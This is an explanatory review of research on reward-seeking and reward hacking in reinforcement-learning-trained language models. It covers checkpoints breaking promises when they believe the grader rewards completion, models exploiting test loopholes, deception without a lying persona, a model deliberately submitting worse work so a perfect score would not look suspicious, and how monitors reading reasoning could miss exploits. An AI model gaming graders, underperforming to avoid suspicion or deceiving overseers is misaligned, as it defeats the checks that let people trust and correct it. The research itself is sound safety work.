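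Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

1. Generate documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. Generate a second set with the two preferences swapped.
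2. Fine-tune one copy of a checkpoint on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead. But a capable model might recognise the statement as a test, or not believe it.

In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it would be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

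| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty scored well. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have judged it more honest than the earlier checkpoint.

The researchers found a similar trend with morally neutral preferences, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The trend was much stronger on some evaluations than on others. Released models may behave differently because they also go through safety training.

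Learning to cheat also increased reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Of the results on progression, this one supports the critics most directly, because the model seems to have learned a general aim from a specific trick.

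### Why a general aim may outlast the tricks that taught it

Training reinforces a trick only on the kinds of task where it works. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, deleting a particular test file might help on one of them, but working out what the grader checks could help on all hundred. The more varied the training, the larger the advantage of the general strategy.

*Physics of RL*, a forum essay, turns this intuition into a toy model. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a habit specific to the task. Both approaches improve with use, and practice on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. Reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided there are enough different tasks. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplied the variety of tasks needed by roughly the same factor. *Toward a Science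 of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (2026), also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, even when total computing stays the same.

The toy model depends on reward-seeking raising scores on average from the start, and on skill at it carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward on that task, an assumption it calls unrealistic. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort that a model might better spend on the task. Another comment pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks very well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen every widely useful skill, and developers want most of those skills.

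*Reward is not the optimization target* makes an older and more basic objection. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation came before a reward, so if a model never thought about reward before getting it, training has no such thought to strengthen. This is right in general, but it is less reassuring for models that already reason about graders, as the two o3 checkpoints did in 30% to 32% of transcripts on the evaluations that targeted reward-seeking.

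Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of several motives that would do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Telling a model that an exploit is allowed could help, because a model that follows instructions then scores as well as one that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues caution that this method only partly fixes the problem and can still have unwanted effects on other behaviour.

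### Understanding the grader before cheating

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns as it comes to cheat. They trained seven open models on programming-contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes: the early exit, the object that equals everything, and a settings file that can interfere with the tests. They paused at regular points to ask the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and, if it was wrong but would pass, why.

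The model's answers improved in that order, and all three kinds improved before cheating became common. In the main experiment, the share of programs that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%. Models whose answers showed a good grasp of the loopholes tended to cheat heavily later, even if they rarely cheated at the time. A developer could use such questions as an early warning.

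One example shows how the model's reasoning changed. Asked to sort a list, the model did so at step 20. At step 40 it instead wrote an object that compares equal to everything and described this as a way of "ensuring equality with the target", apparently taking it for a solution. At step 80 it was unsure whether the object counted. At step 140 it wrote "This is not solving the problem" and submitted the object anyway. In this case the model used the trick before it recognized it as one, so a monitor looking for an admission would have found one only at step 140.

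Blocking loopholes didn't remove what the models had learned. When Beigi and colleagues closed some of them, the models turned to those that remained, as the Qwen model did after its developers' first patch. Checking what the grader accepts is still useful after a patch has stopped one trick from working. When the researchers switched to an accurate grader partway through training, cheating subsided, but the model could still explain the loopholes when asked. Cheating returned quickly once the flawed tests were restored.

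Even at the end point, the motive is familiar. Students write what they think the examiner wants, and employees break promises when their bonus depends on it. Plenty of human cheats have also thought of handing in worse work to avoid suspicion, as Claude Mythos did in an example that Højmark and colleagues quote from Anthropic's report on the model. It obtained the right answers without authorisation and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

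The methods have no such limit. A model that aims to satisfy its grader will do whatever the grader accepts, and some graders accept very strange things. If a judge gives full marks to a lone "{", a model that had worked this out would write "{", and anyone could understand why. How strange the exploit looks would then depend on the grader's flaws and hardly at all on human text.

### An aim that no character has

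Marks and colleagues describe a router view, in which a mechanism chooses among characters. On this view, familiar behaviour could serve an unfamiliar aim. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, though none of the characters wanted it.

Their example of deception is even clearer. A network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be generally knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob really doesn't know about the Olympics, so no character lies, but the user is still deceived.

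A coding model could cheat in the same way. It might play a careful engineer when the tests are thorough and, when they are weak, a hurried contractor who honestly believes a rough draft is good enough. A monitor that read the contractor's reasoning would find low standards but no intention to exploit anything. The exploit would be the choice of character, which doesn't appear in either character's reasoning. To find it, someone would have to compare behaviour across many tasks and notice that quality falls wherever checking is weak.

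This is the clearest case of an aim that no human character has, but the router view also implies limits on how strange a model can be. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude compared with the characters it selects. Its aim should be easy to predict from the training, it may not work in situations far from that training, and the model would still behave like some recognisable character at any moment. They present the router as a possibility and haven't shown that any model contains one.

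Some writers expect stronger training to break even this limit. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum essay, argues that weak reinforcement learning may look like choosing among characters, but that strong reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, whether or not it resembles a person. The essay also asks where the change would occur and how to measure it. So far, the claim is mostly a prediction.

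### Known steps in a new order

A model can also arrive at a new exploit without any change of aim. If an exploit takes three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, the base model completes it in 0.1% of attempts. Training that raises each chance to 90% raises the overall success rate to 73%.

This can happen even if the full exploit never occurs in training. One task might reward reading configuration files, another working out how a program checks its input, and a third writing results in a required format. All three skills are legitimate, but together they are most of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed to submit invented accuracy figures in Thaman's benchmark. This weakens the argument from sampling, which assumes that training can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it by chance.

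Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the effect on algebra. They invented four unusual systems of rules, including one based on Rubik's Cube, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them problems that needed two to five operations in a row. A model with a 30% chance of getting each step right has about a 0.24% chance of solving a five-step problem, and will usually fail all of 128 attempts. With a 70% chance on each step, it has about a 17% chance of solving the problem. After training on single steps, the models solved some problems that they had seemed unable to solve. Their success rate on long problems followed the product of their rates on the separate steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

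The study did not involve cheating, and real exploits differ from algebra in two ways. Exploits should be harder, because a model has to think of a new exploit before it can carry it out, whereas an algebra problem states what to compute. But an agent that fails at one step can often try again, so its chance of finishing may be much higher than the product.

The closest evidence from cheating is indirect. Rogero writes that several sources have observed more complex exploits with more steps. The attack on Hugging Face and Claude Opus 4.6's decoding of the BrowseComp answers both fit the idea that models are getting better at combining known steps. But nobody has measured how often the corresponding base models would have produced either sequence, or shown that training on the separate steps was responsible.

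Long sequences are very hard to anticipate. With 20 known actions there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, more than any developer can list. But if a developer completely blocks one step, every sequence that depends on it fails, however reliable the other steps are. This works only until the model finds a substitute for the blocked step.

A reviewer with the full record could still follow such an exploit step by step, since each step would be familiar and only the combination would be new. That helps an investigator afterwards much more than it helps a monitor that sees only a few actions at once, each of which looks like ordinary work.

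### Goblins, and other things that models inherit from models

So far, "inherited exploits" has meant exploits learned from what people wrote. But models now also learn from other models' outputs and from what people write about those models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a harmless oddity spread in this way. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI later traced the increase mainly to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward for playful style had also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problems.

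The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where training had rewarded it. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But as mentions increased during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then used some outputs from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, though it never had a Nerdy setting. Its fine-tuning data also contained suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

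The word "goblin" is easy to read, but nobody predicted that models would develop a habit of using it, and none of the usual warning signs, such as a falling test score, revealed the habit. People noticed it because the word is funny. An equally arbitrary habit that nobody found funny, such as a slight preference for one software library, could pass from model to model unnoticed for much longer. Khalifa and colleagues' models picked up an exploit in a similar way, by learning from another AI's solutions.

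Descriptions of cheating can change how often a model cheats, even without examples. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. In one, Claude often exploits its rewards, and in the other it never does. Further training on the first collection raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second instead lowered it to 3.5%.

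The effect on serious cheating was small. A smaller model trained on the first collection tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks, up from 0.02%. Realistic post-training brought this rate back to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception, though slight increases in milder reward hacking remained. Hu and colleagues also used far more text on the subject than training data would normally contain, and one of their models showed no increase.

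In a further, more worrying experiment, the researchers took models that had read the first collection of documents but showed little sign of reward-seeking after fine-tuning, and gave them reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating. These models became much more reward-seeking than models that had not read the documents. Reading about cheating may therefore leave a tendency that later training brings out.

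Publishing an unfamiliar exploit makes it part of the human record, along with its name. Once researchers publish a list of strange strings that fool a judge, for example, defenders can block the strings, and any model that trains on the list can inherit them. Feedback through data therefore spreads exploits more readily than it makes them unrecognisable, at least where people publish what they find. The danger is greater for habits that nobody has described and that pass between models through a company's own data.

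Training text can also teach models good behaviour. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to it. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made models behave better, and adding descriptions of malicious AI made them behave worse.

### Has anyone seen the progression happen?

None of these studies, and none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI, showed a language model moving from a familiar exploit to one that people could not recognise. The argument that this can happen rests on separate mechanisms, some with good experimental support, and on an inference about where those mechanisms lead.

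Some judges accept nonsense strings, so unfamiliar exploits do exist. But models did not reach those strings through human-like cheating. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the order was closer to the reverse, with the model first producing a lone "{" and later switching to "Thought process:", which at least resembles the start of an answer.

The lack of direct evidence that familiar tricks lead to unfamiliar ones is a weak reason for confidence that they don't, because most of the experiments were very unlikely to produce such evidence. Researchers usually plant loopholes they understand and count how often models use them. Beigi and colleagues' models ended up with familiar exploits partly because the researchers had built in three familiar ones.

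They label a solution a hack if it does well on the flawed tests but fails almost all of the complete ones, so they can identify a hack without recognising the trick. This suggests a better experiment. A developer could train a model against graders with ordinary, unplanned flaws, collect every solution that fits this definition, and ask experienced programmers to explain how each one passed. If the share they couldn't explain grew during training, that would be direct evidence of the progression critics fear.
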